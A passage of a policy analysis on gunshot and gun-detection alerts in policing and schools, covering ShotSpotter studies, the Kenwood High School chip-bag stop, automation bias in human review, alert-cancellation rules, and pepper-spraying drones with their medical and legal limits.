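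In the largest study of ShotSpotter, Piza and colleagues compared streets in the coverage areas of Kansas City and Chicago with a weighted mix of similar streets outside them. Police collected about 30 percent more ballistic evidence in Kansas City's coverage area. In Chicago, police were 45 percent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting. But police did not solve more shootings in either city, and the number of people shot did not fall.

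In Durham, ShotSpotter helped mainly by detecting shots that nobody reported by phone. Those alerts led to arrests in 7 incidents. When residents also called 911, ShotSpotter made no difference to arrests or evidence, even though officers arrived sooner.

Officers who answer an alert are not available for other emergencies. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used the different dates on which Chicago's police districts adopted ShotSpotter to measure its effect on 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. With ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send officers to those calls, officers arrived 13 percent later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9 percent.

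After Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, average response times in the areas that had used the system fell by 4.2 minutes, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. SoundThinking replies in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the comparison ignores the seasons. The ShotSpotter areas were slower than the rest of the city in the summer of 2024 and faster the next winter, and the large differences began only in December, three months after the shutdown. The objection is reasonable, and Topper and Ferrazares' study is stronger evidence because it compares districts over many different start dates.

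Studies of deaths are less conclusive. *Firearm Acoustic Detection in Hartford, Connecticut* (Gontarz, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2021) compared 89 gunshot patients whose shootings ShotSpotter had detected with 68 whose shootings it had not. Both groups took about 19 minutes to reach a hospital after someone called an ambulance. In the detected group, 14.6 percent of patients died, compared with 19.1 percent in the other group. With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance or a real benefit. The study also left out people who died at the scene and the 230 patients who did not arrive by ambulance.

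A much larger study, a working paper described by Hecke (2026) in *Study*, came out in November 2026. It covers more than 41,000 shooting victims in Chicago from 2010 to 2024 and compares shootings on either side of the borders between police districts with and without ShotSpotter. Victims on the ShotSpotter side were less likely to die, a difference that would amount to about 49 fewer deaths a year. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers calculated that settling the question by standard methods would take about 87 years of data.

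They argue that a city should not wait that long. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the federal government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing one a year would justify the contract's cost. They estimate a 70 to 99.6 percent chance that the benefits exceeded the costs, and they reach the higher figure by assuming that ShotSpotter did not cause more shootings. But the $9 million covers only the contract, and the slower responses to other emergencies may also cause deaths.

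Chicago is revising a plan to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

### What a gunshot alert justifies

A suspected gunshot justifies sending police at a lower probability than a suspected gun does. There is usually time for a second look at a suspected gun, but after a shot, someone may be bleeding and the shooter may fire again.

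In the earlier example, the threshold for sending armed police was 20 percent, and a shooting in progress made the benefit of force 27 times as large. If it also multiplies the benefit of sending police by 27, from 4,000 points to 108,000, while the harm to a harmless person stays at 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 109.

Many outdoor shots hit nobody. In Durham, 52 of the 282 confirmed incidents had a victim. If the larger benefit applies only to that share of shots, the average benefit falls to about 20,000 points and the threshold rises to about 5 percent. Even if every unconfirmed alert was false, an alert with New York's 13 percent chance of being correct would still justify sending officers, while a camera alert with the same chance would not.

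A camera alert shows a particular person, but a gunshot alert gives only a place and a time. That is a reason to go there, but hardly any reason to suspect whoever is there. Durham's police responded to alerts with two cars, normally without lights or sirens, and told officers not to detain or arrest anyone "based solely on a ShotSpotter notification." Chicago's inspector general found that some of the city's officers had cited frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping people or patting them down.

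An alert inside a school can also justify locking classroom doors before anyone reviews it. New York's alerts took an average of 43 seconds to reach the police, and the shooting at Antioch High School lasted 17 seconds. A mistaken lockdown frightens students, but staff can end it once they have checked the hallway. Sending an ambulance at the same time as the police could save minutes. In Hartford, ambulance crews did not receive the alerts and had to wait for the police to tell them about a victim.

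Teachers and students will almost always report gunfire inside a school themselves, so a detector mainly adds speed and a location. The location may be more useful than the speed when several teachers press their panic buttons at once.

The case for acting at once also depends on how often the detector is wrong. Suppose someone fires a gun inside 200 of the roughly 100,000 American public schools each year, and every school has a detector that catches every shot but also raises one false alarm a year. About 1 alert in 500 would then be correct, which is below the 1-in-109 threshold for sending armed police on the alert alone. To meet that threshold, false alarms would have to fall to about one per school every five years.

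## Checking an alert before police are sent

Most alerts that reach a school are wrong, so whoever checks them often decides whether a harmless student meets a teacher or an armed officer. In the best-documented case of a check that failed to protect a student, reviewers recognized a false alarm at a Maryland high school within two minutes and canceled it, but police still arrived 17 minutes later with their guns drawn.

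### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride. A camera covering the spot was running Omnilert's gun-detection software. Baltimore County Public Schools published its timeline eight days later. The students' version comes from their November 2026 complaint, which their lawyers summarize in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, and from Allen's interview with The Baltimore Banner.

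| Time | Officials and Omnilert | The students |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software flags an object. Omnilert's reviewers think it looks like a gun and pass it on within seconds. | The object was a bag of chips, and the reviewers missed the error. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it. | They agree. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer. He calls the local precinct because it is after school hours. | The principal sent a screenshot without checking that the alert was still active. |
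| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, answering a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. | Officers pointed guns at four students, ordered them to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. |

The principal reported the alert 11 minutes after the safety office had canceled it. This conflicts with Ray and Boitey's version, in which the school's own officer cleared the alert after the principal had called the police.

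The two sides disagree most about whether the bag looked like a gun in the image. Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, said it did because of the lighting, the bag's coloring and the way Allen held it, and that it still does to most people who know it isn't a gun. Allen, whom police showed the image, told the Banner, "In no sort of way did that look like a gun." Omnilert says its privacy policy prevents it from releasing the image, so outsiders cannot judge.

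Maryland's inspector general for education gave a third description in a November 2025 report. According to The Baltimore Banner's account of the report, the software reacted to Allen's hand and to an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond his fingers, near his hip or pocket. Allen says he put the empty bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police came, so the camera may have caught him putting it away.

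Accounts of the stop also vary. The complaint says officers handcuffed all four students, while Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, wrote that they handcuffed Allen and held the others at gunpoint. Allen's grandfather said there were eight guns. The police department said its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time."

### How a canceled alert reached the police

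Officially, only trained staff in the school system's safety department validate or cancel alerts, and they notify the police only if they validate one. Principals get the same messages "for awareness purposes." In practice, a principal could also tell the school resource officer, who could call the precinct, and neither had to check whether the alert was still active.

The school system was unsure of the rule. Its spokeswoman first told the Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the officer, but later clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security staff.

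Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, and any of them could set off a response. Even with ten police recipients, whoever sent the officers from the precinct appears not to have known about the cancellation, although the department's liaison had taken part in it.

The cancellation came in a separate text message. The principal had opened the link in the original alert, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation. The principal told investigators about trying to reach safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. That is a more careful response than the complaint describes, but if the principal's calls went unanswered, the official route had failed too.

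The district told investigators that it had trained principals and assistant principals in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs to show who had been trained. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

The message also became more certain as people passed it on. Omnilert sent a picture for the school to assess, and by 7:23 the police were responding to a person with a weapon. Matthews reports that, according to the complaint, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. But fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached county staff required telling the police, which suggests a much lower probability. If the reviewer in the earlier examples rejected an alert with a 1 percent chance of being a real gun, that chance would fall to about 1 in 940. Under the F / (F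 + M) rule, sending armed police required a 20 percent chance, which is nearly 200 times as high.

Leaving a caller's doubts out of a message to police can be fatal. In Cleveland in 2014, a man called 911 about someone with a gun in a park and said the gun was probably fake and the person was probably a juvenile. The call taker did not pass this on. An officer shot Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a toy gun, within about two seconds of arriving.

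### What the inspector general recommended

The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format.
- Executive staff and the police should have training on the alert procedures twice a year.

The district said it would adopt them and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that month. Administrators with concerns are now supposed to contact one of two executive directors, and the police department promised to remind school resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

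These changes make the mistake less likely, but most depend on a worried principal remembering a rule. Sending alerts to fewer people would be more reliable. Charles County, Maryland, which also installed Omnilert in 2023, sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner. His team checks an alert before involving the police. In most cases he sends the principal a picture, asks who the student is and contacts the parents if the gun was a toy.

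Stoddard reported no false positives in the district. He evidently doesn't count toy guns, and Baltimore County, which has far more students, would get more alerts whatever procedure it used. But his procedure would have ended the Kenwood incident at 7:06, because the principal would have had no alert to forward.

### The clarinet lockdown

On December 9, 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. The company's reviewers had looked at the image and passed it on. The student was wearing a military costume for a Christmas-themed dress-up day and holding the clarinet like a rifle.

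The Washington Post, which read the police report, wrote that officers expected to find a man in camouflage with a rifle at his shoulder. They found no gunman and checked with dispatchers, who said that, on a closer look, the object might be a band instrument. The student was hiding in the band room with frightened classmates.

Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told the Post that neither the company nor the school thought it had made an error, because sending the police was better than not sending them. A company spokesperson told Ars Technica that customers ask it to forward an image if there is any doubt about whether the threat is real.

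Telling a first reviewer to forward every doubtful image is reasonable, since a gun she rejects may get no second look. But her approval then means only that a gun is possible, and the police and the school may take it as confirmation. Someone looked closely enough to identify the clarinet only after officers were already searching the building, and that closer look could have happened before they went in.

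A school should ask its supplier how sure the reviewers must be before they forward an image. If they forward every image they have any doubt about, the school needs a reviewer of its own. Baltimore County had its own reviewers, who canceled an alert that Omnilert's staff had approved about a minute earlier.

### What experiments show about human review

People who check a machine's judgment tend to agree with it, even when they have the skill to see that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists got about 80 percent of the images right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20 percent right and the most experienced about 45 percent.

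Seeing other evidence does not always help a person catch a false alert. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. Many followed its mistaken advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. They also missed problems that the aid did not flag, which volunteers working without it usually caught.

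In a follow-up experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that teams of two made these errors as often as people working alone. Warning people about the tendency beforehand reduced the number who followed bad advice, but not the number who missed problems the aid had also missed. So the training that the inspector general recommended could help reviewers reject false alarms if it covers this tendency as well as the procedure. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same image and label is less promising.

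Short deadlines probably make people rely more on the machine. In Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues' *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), people predicted whether students would pass a course after seeing an AI system's prediction. They had 10 to 25 seconds per case, and those with more time were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. Suppliers' promises of a decision within a few seconds would leave reviewers with 10 seconds or less.

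Even shorter deadlines can bring out prejudice. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), the psychologist Keith Payne briefly showed white participants a Black or a white face, then a picture of a gun or a tool. When they had to answer within half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one. Alert reviewers usually have longer than that, but the result is a reason to take seriously the question Allen's grandfather raised about how people, not just the software, judged an image of Black teenagers.

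Reviewers can also miss a real gun, because they hardly ever see one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. Airport security deals with this problem by inserting fictional weapons into screeners' X-ray images, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss.

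None of these experiments used gun alerts, so the exact error rates do not carry over, but the results suggest a better way to run a review. The screen could show the clip without the software's score or the word "gun" and ask what the person is holding. The supplier could mix in staged clips of replica guns and ordinary clips that the software never flagged. Reviewers who know that any clip may be a test have a reason to look at each one, and the district can measure every reviewer's detection and false positive rates.

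### Rules for dispatching and canceling

**One person on duty decides whether to send the police because of an alert.** Anyone else who doubts an alert calls that person. This rule should not stop a teacher who sees a gun from calling 911, because she isn't relying on the software. The person on duty must be reachable at all times, with a deputy who takes over if there is no answer within, say, 20 seconds. Otherwise a principal who can't get through will reasonably call someone else.

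**A cancellation should reach everyone who got the alert and replace the alert itself.** A second text message is not enough, as the principal's case showed. The word "canceled" should appear across the picture, so that anyone who opens the link or zooms in sees it. The cancellation must also reach police dispatchers. The students' lawyers recommend that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. They also want the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation, but that rule needs an exception for new evidence, such as a witness's call.

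**The message should state the uncertainty and include the image.** For example, it might read: "Possible gun, not confirmed. Bus loop, camera 12, 7:04 p.m. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these alerts have needed the police." The figure should come from the district's records, not the software's score. If officers go, the dispatcher should tell them that the report began with software and whether any witness has seen a gun. They should also have the image, so they can compare it with what the student in front of them is holding.

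**An alert lapses unless the person on duty confirms it.** If alerts lapsed after five minutes, the Kenwood alert would have expired at 7:09, eight minutes before the principal passed it on. The alert image should show the expiry time, because cancelling an alert in the app doesn't change a screenshot of it. The school resource officer would then have seen at 7:17 that the alert was no longer valid.

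Under this last rule, an alert about a real gun could expire because nobody looked at it. The system should therefore keep calling the deputy, and then the next person on the list, until somebody has reviewed the clip. If an alert expires without a review, the district should treat that as seriously as a missed gun.

Given Baltimore County's missing attendance logs, the district should also record who has completed the training and remove anyone who hasn't from the list of recipients. A few times a year, it should practice canceling an alert by sending a marked test alert, canceling it a minute later and calling a few recipients to ask whether it is still active.

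### Steps short of force

While an alert is uncertain, staff can take several steps that would do much less harm to an innocent student than an armed response would. The table orders them using the threshold rule and the invented point scale from the earlier table.

| Step | Harm if the alert is false | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look again, at more video or another camera | A few seconds of a reviewer's time | Almost 0 | 100 | Almost any alert |
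| Send or phone a staff member nearby | A brief, awkward conversation | 2 | 500 | 1 in 250 |
| Speak by loudspeaker | A public accusation, and perhaps some panic | 20 | 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Lock the doors of the whole school | About 1,000 frightened students and a lost lesson | 500 | 4,500 | 10% |
| Send armed police | Guns pointed at a student, handcuffs, and a small chance of a death | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

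Looking again should include the video after the flagged moment. A student who pulls a chip out of the object has settled the question.

Sending a staff member is the quickest way to settle many cases, but it could put an unarmed adult in front of a gunman. Phoning someone who can already see the student from a distance is safer. The caller should ask what the boy on the bench is holding, without mentioning a gun. At Kenwood, a coach could perhaps have answered.

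A loudspeaker lets someone talk to the student without going near him. That person might ask him to put down what he is holding and step away from it, and most students with a bag of chips would do so. Everyone nearby would hear, though, and a student who has a gun might run or start shooting. The person should phrase the message as a request that also makes sense to someone who has done nothing wrong.

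Locking the doors protects people in classrooms, but it can trap others in the hallway with an attacker. It also frightens children. ElSherief and colleagues (2021) studied social media posts from 114 school communities and found that signs of stress and anxiety rose by about 40 percent in the three months after active shooter drills. Posts are a crude measure of mental health, and the study had no data on false alarms, but a lockdown that students believe is real is probably worse than a drill. Locking only the outside doors, or the doors of one wing, does much less harm.

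Sending police can cause harm that lasts long after they leave. A month after the stop, Allen was in therapy and avoiding the benches where he had been sitting, his grandfather told the Banner.

Suppose an alert has a 1 percent chance of being real, which is about the highest chance that Baltimore County's record suggests for alerts that reached its staff. That justifies a second look and a phone call to someone nearby. If the school's reviewer then confirms a gun, and she is right as often as in the earlier examples, the chance rises to about 15 percent. That is enough to justify making a loudspeaker announcement and locking the doors, but not sending armed police. If the coach also reports a gun, and he is as reliable as the teacher in the earlier example, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

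The 15 percent is probably too high, because only the most gun-like objects get past both the software and the supplier's reviewers. If the school's reviewer wrongly confirms half of those, her confirmation raises the chance to only 1.8 percent. The coach's report would still raise it to 48 percent, well above the threshold for sending police. A report from someone who can see the student is therefore stronger evidence than a second review of the image.

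### Does checking cost lives?

Suppliers argue that a school should not wait to respond. When Baltimore County bought Omnilert, the company's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the automated response after detection "ultimately determines whether lives are lost or saved," according to Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023). The product can lock doors and notify the police automatically. Alaimo defends the clarinet alert on the same grounds, that an unnecessary response is better than a late one.

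Fraser and Alaimo are right that seconds matter once someone starts shooting. When many witnesses are reporting gunfire, nobody should hold back police in order to check a camera image. A slow review could also waste the main advantage of camera software, which is a warning before the first shot.

But false alarms are so numerous that sending police without checking could do considerable harm. By the lower of the two estimates for Baltimore County, staff at each school receive an alert about every 45 days, or about eight a year. If all of the roughly 100,000 public schools in the United States had the same system, they would get about 800,000 alerts a year. Federal statisticians counted four active shooter incidents at schools in 2022. If cameras had caught all four attackers before the first shot, and skipping a one-minute check had saved one life each time, four lives would have been saved.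 Sending armed officers to all 800,000 alerts unchecked would still have caused more deaths than it prevented if more than 1 in 200,000 of those visits had ended in a death.

Nobody knows how often such visits would kill someone. Whether skipping the check saves lives also depends on how many shootings a faster response could affect, because most gunfire at schools comes from disputes, not planned massacres. If skipping the check saved 100 lives a year instead of four, the visits would have to kill someone more than 1 time in 8,000 to cancel out the benefit. To argue seriously against checking, a supplier would have to show that its cameras give enough warning to save that many lives, and Omnilert's software gave no warning at Antioch.

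Reviewers at Kenwood would have had enough time to check the alert while officers drove to the school, as suggested earlier. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal reported the alert, and the safety office's review had taken no more than two minutes. If the office had asked for officers at 7:04 and they had taken just as long to arrive, the reviewers would have canceled the alert about four minutes before the officers reached the school. Officers could be instructed to wait nearby, out of sight, until the person on duty confirms a gun or someone reports shots.

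A district should finish checking an alert before requesting police unless it has shown in a drill that it can call officers back. It does not need to finish the check first if someone reports gunfire or seeing a gun.

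## Rules for using less-lethal force

At most schools, a wrong alert becomes dangerous when armed officers arrive, but at a few, a company's pilots can now use force before any officer gets there, and they may have only seconds to decide.

### The drones and the state trials

NPR's *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026) reports that Mithril Defense stores its Campus Guardian Angel drones near the ceiling in boxes that look like air-conditioning units. Deltona High School, north of Orlando, has about 1,700 students and planned for 39 drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reports that Florida's legislature paid $557,000 for a trial at Deltona and two other high schools, near Fort Lauderdale and in Tallahassee, and has since approved another $564,000. Georgia has set aside about $500,000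 for five schools. In Colorado, John Adams Academy, a new charter school, is paying for its own drones, though some parents have questioned the system and its funding, according to Denver7 (2026).

Staff summon the drones with a phone app, a panic button, a call or a text. Justin Marston, the company's chief executive, told NPR that the drones come out only when a staff member reports an imminent threat to life. The drones would not break up a fight, but they might intervene if one of the students pulled a knife.

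The alarm goes to the company's control room in Austin, whose staff include five racing pilots, former 911 dispatchers and former SWAT officers. In 2025, Marston said that staff could use the school's cameras to check whether a threat was real before launching the drones (Magill, 2025, *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*). More recently, The Texas Tribune's *Photos* described staff investigating an alert while they activate the drones. Launching during the investigation is reasonable, since a launch by itself harms nobody, but the drones may reach a hallway before anyone knows whether the alarm is real.

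The company aims to respond within 5 seconds of a call, confront the attacker within 15, and "degrade or incapacitate" him within 50, according to The Washington Times (2025). The drones cannot open doors. They carry lances that can break windows, but not those coated with ballistic film. A lockdown therefore blocks the drones as well as the attacker, and they cannot reach a gunman who shuts himself in a classroom. In that case, Marston told Magill, the drones would guard the area outside.

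No public report yet describes a pilot using a drone in a real shooting. Florida plans to evaluate its trial by counting violent incidents, measuring response times and asking parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. The trials are unlikely to show whether the drones stop attackers, because active shooter incidents are so rare. With about four a year among roughly 100,000 public schools, nine average schools would see one about every 2,800 years.

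### Who may authorize force

The company has given different accounts of who may authorize force. In April 2025, Marston told Magill that the company was still working out who would take responsibility for using force, partly because of the limits on what private security guards may do. By November, only a sworn school district officer could authorize it, according to The Washington Times.

Later accounts do not repeat that rule. DW's *Could drones help stop school shootings in the US* (May 2026) reported that the drones use force "if authorized," but did not say who authorizes it. The same month, the company's director of tactical operations, Khristof Oborski, told AFP that if an attacker is shooting people, "we go straight to" ramming or pepper gel. In August, Marston told NPR that the pilots fly "under the direction of our tactical teams."

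The company's own tactical staff therefore probably direct the use of force now, perhaps with a district's advance permission, but no public contract or state document appears to settle the question. The November rule would also be hard to follow in Georgia, which plans to try the drones in schools with and without resource officers. A district should write the rule into its contract because it cannot rely on press reports.

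The order of escalation depends on what the attacker is doing. If a student is walking down a hallway with a gun, Oborski said, the operators try to persuade him through the drone to put it down. If he refuses, they can escalate to sirens, then pepper, then ramming.

Once someone is shooting, the pilots can skip the milder steps. In ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026), co-founder Bill King said that when a gunman is firing into classrooms, as at Parkland, "we escalate a lot faster." NPR's description of ramming as a last resort can therefore apply only before the shooting starts.

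### How long school shootings last

Marston's main argument is speed. "Most mass shootings are over in two minutes," he said in Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026), while police usually take longer than that to arrive. He has also made the different claim that most of the deaths come in the first two minutes.

The FBI's *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States Between 2000 and 2013* (Blair and Schweit, 2014) does not support the first claim. Of the 63 incidents of known length, 23 (37 percent) ended within two minutes and 44 (70 percent) within five minutes. Most of the attacks were not at schools, and the 97 incidents of unknown length may have been shorter or longer.

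The second claim is true of some of the best-known school attacks.

| School | How long the shooting lasted | When the harm came | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbine, 1999 | Nearly 50 minutes | 10 of the 13 people killed were in the library, which the gunmen entered about 10 minutes after the first shots | Outside, hallways, library |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Under 5 minutes | Throughout | Mainly two classrooms |
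| Parkland, 2018 | Just under 4 minutes | 24 of the 34 people shot were hit in the first two minutes | Hallways, firing into classrooms |
| Uvalde, 2022 | 77 minutes until police killed the gunman | More than 100 of about 142 shots came in the first three minutes | Two connected classrooms |
| Antioch, 2025 | 17 seconds | All of it | Cafeteria |

Parkland is the best case for the drones because the gunman stayed in the hallways. If a teacher had pressed a button 15 seconds after the first shot and the drones had met the company's 50-second target, they would have stopped him after 65 seconds. He shot 24 people on the first floor in about 104 seconds. At a steady rate, he would have shot about 9 of them after the 65th second. He later shot 10 more people upstairs. Drones that worked perfectly might therefore have spared about 19 of the 34 victims.

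The drones could have done almost nothing at Antioch. Even if someone had pressed a button at the first shot, they would have arrived at about the time the shooting ended. At Uvalde and Sandy Hook, their ability to help would have depended on whether they arrived before the gunman entered a classroom and whether its door was open.

Even a drone that arrives in time may not stop the attacker. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms, told The Washington Times that a killer can keep shooting through distractions. EFF says the demonstrations it has seen involve stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. Nobody has published an independent measurement of how often ramming or pepper gel stops a moving shooter.

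Marston also argues that the drones would protect police. According to Community Impact's *Boerne ISD hosts drone demonstration to respond to campus intruders* (2026), he said the FBI had found that an officer gets shot in half of mass shootings. The FBI study actually found that officers were killed or wounded in 21 of the 45 incidents in which they engaged the attacker, which is 13 percent of all 160 incidents. The risk to officers who go in is still high, and live video of the attacker's position would probably reduce it even if the drones never used force.

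### Hitting the wrong person

Curtis Lavarello, who leads the School Safety Advocacy Council, a consultancy, told the Inquirer he worried that a drone might target a fleeing student, a pilot might mistake a police officer for the attacker, or a teacher might raise a false alarm.

A security system could easily mistake a fleeing student for the attacker because hallways fill up during an attack. At Parkland, the fire alarm went off, and third-floor students came out into the hallway before the gunman reached them. Attackers are often students too, and they can look like everyone else in a narrow video image.

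Police have mistaken a rescuer for an attacker before. In Arvada, Colorado, in 2021, Johnny Hurley shot a gunman who had just killed a police officer, then picked up the gunman's rifle. Another officer saw him with it and killed him. At a school, a resource officer in plain clothes or an armed teacher could look just as suspicious to a pilot in Austin, who cannot know every adult in the building.

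False alarms will far outnumber attacks. If staff at each school mistakenly reported a shooter once every ten years, there would be about 2,500 mistaken launches for every real active shooter incident. Most would end harmlessly if the pilots saw an ordinary hallway. The danger comes from the few in which they see something ambiguous, such as a student running with a dark umbrella.

The drones can hurt people even when the pilot has identified the attacker correctly. EFF asks what happens to the people behind a drone if the attacker shoots at it. One critic feared that a misfire would spray children with pepper, according to Central Florida Public Media (2025).

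### What the weapons do to people

Pepper gel and pepper balls contain capsaicin, the chemical that makes chili peppers hot, or a similar chemical. These chemicals cause intense pain in the eyes and skin, make the eyelids close and can tighten the airways. *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies covering 5,131 people injured by tear gas or pepper spray. Two died and 58 suffered permanent disabilities, but about three-quarters of the injuries were minor.

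These figures are a poor guide to the risk for any one person who gets sprayed, because the studies mostly counted people with injuries. Kearney, Hiatt and colleagues (2014) provide a better estimate from 3,671 pepper spray exposures reported to California's poison centers over ten years. About 1 in 15 people had symptoms severe enough to need a medical evaluation. That may still overstate the risk, since people with mild symptoms often don't call.

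The American Academy of Pediatrics warned in 2018 that chemical agents such as tear gas do more harm to children because they are smaller and breathe faster. In 1996, doctors reported that a four-week-old baby who was accidentally sprayed with a self-defense device needed a machine to supply oxygen to the blood. High school students are much closer to adults, but about 1 in 15 American children has asthma, or more than 100 students in a school the size of Deltona. Gel drifts less than a spray or the powder from a pepper ball, so it is the better choice in a crowded hallway.

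Projectiles are more dangerous than irritants. In a companion review of rubber bullets and similar rounds, Haar and colleagues counted 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Strikes to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and most of the disabilities. In Boston in 2004, police fired a pepper-filled projectile that hit 21-year-old Victoria Snelgrove in the eye and killed her.

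No medical study of people rammed by these drones appears to exist, but the energy of an impact can be calculated from the drone's weight and speed. Reported weights range from two to six pounds. At 60 miles per hour, a two-pound drone carries about 240 foot-pounds of energy, nearly three times as much as a 90-mile-per-hour fastball. A six-pound drone at 70 miles per hour carries about 980 foot-pounds.

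For comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that most drones flying over people outdoors not injure anyone more severely than a rigid object transferring 11 or 25 foot-pounds would, depending on where they fly. A drone flexes and breaks when it hits someone, so it transfers only part of its energy, but even a tenth of the lighter drone's energy would roughly equal the higher limit.

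A blow to the head, or a fall caused by one, could kill. A blow to the chest at the wrong moment in the heartbeat can also stop the heart, which is called commotio cordis. Most victims are children and teenagers, often hit by a baseball at an ordinary speed. A drone spreads its impact over a larger area than a baseball does, which may reduce the risk, but nobody has tested this. Propellers can also cut people. In 2015, an 18-month-old boy in England lost an eye when a hobby drone's propeller hit it.

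Even the mildest measures can harm people nearby. Strobe lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which is most common in the young, and a loud bang in a hallway can damage hearing.

### Reasonable force

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires that the force police use to stop someone be reasonable. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done with the same information, and to consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. Judges must also allow for split-second decisions. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) set a stricter rule for deadly force against a fleeing suspect. Police need good reason to believe that he poses a serious danger to others, and they should warn him first where feasible.

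An active shooter easily meets these conditions, but cases involving mistakes are harder. If a pilot deliberately rams a student he mistakes for the attacker, a court would ask whether a reasonable officer could have made the same mistake. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider all the circumstances, not only the moment of threat. A court could therefore consider whether the pilot had ignored a message that the alarm was false. A student who breathes in drifting pepper has a weaker legal claim, because the Fourth Amendment generally covers only people the government meant to stop.

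In 2015, a federal judge ruled that police in Birmingham, Alabama, had used excessive force when they pepper-sprayed high school students who posed no serious threat. An appeals court later reversed other parts of the judgment. Constitutional limits on force bind governments, and whether they also bind a company's pilots depends on how closely the company works with the school and the police.

The United Nations sets a more detailed standard. Under its *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), officers should try nonviolent means first and use no more force than the threat requires. Governments should evaluate less-lethal weapons carefully to protect uninvolved people. The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) adds rules for each kind of weapon. Police should not use chemical irritants in closed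 spaces that lack ventilation or a way out. They should fire impact projectiles only at a violent person who poses an imminent threat of injury, and should aim at the legs or lower abdomen.

American courts do not enforce the guidance, but it points to two problems with the drones. A school hallway with its classroom doors locked is close to the kind of enclosed space where the guidance advises against using irritants. A pilot who flies a drone at 60 miles per hour into a running person may not be able to choose where on the body it hits.

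### Federal and state rules on armed drones

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 bars people from flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" unless the FAA authorizes it. The law defines the term as anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. Marston told Magill that the law permits pepper and flash-bangs. He may be right about pepper gel, but it is harder to tell whether the law restricts hitting someone with the drone, since it seems to cover weapons that a drone carries and not the drone itself.

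The FAA does not regulate flight inside a building, but the Volusia Sheriff's Office says in *Volusia County Schools selected for pilot program using drone tech* that the drones can reach any point on campus. A drone crossing a courtyard or parking lot is in airspace the FAA controls, so a district should ask which approvals the company has for outdoor flight.

State rules vary, and most concern the police. The Illinois Attorney General's list of limits on police drones includes a ban on lethal and less-lethal weapons. North Dakota banned only lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, which left less-lethal ones legal. Florida prohibits anyone from operating a drone with an attached weapon, and its general definition of a weapon includes some chemical devices. A Florida school district should therefore get written legal advice on pepper drones, even though the legislature is paying for them.

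A rule for police drones may not apply to a company's drones. In Washington, the Metropolitan Police Department's *Frequently Asked Questions About MPD's Drones Policy* rules out any weapon on the department's drones, including less-lethal ones. Yet The Washington Times reported in November 2025 that a private embassy school in the city was hosting a test of Campus Guardian Angel drones.

### Axon's drones and San Francisco's robots

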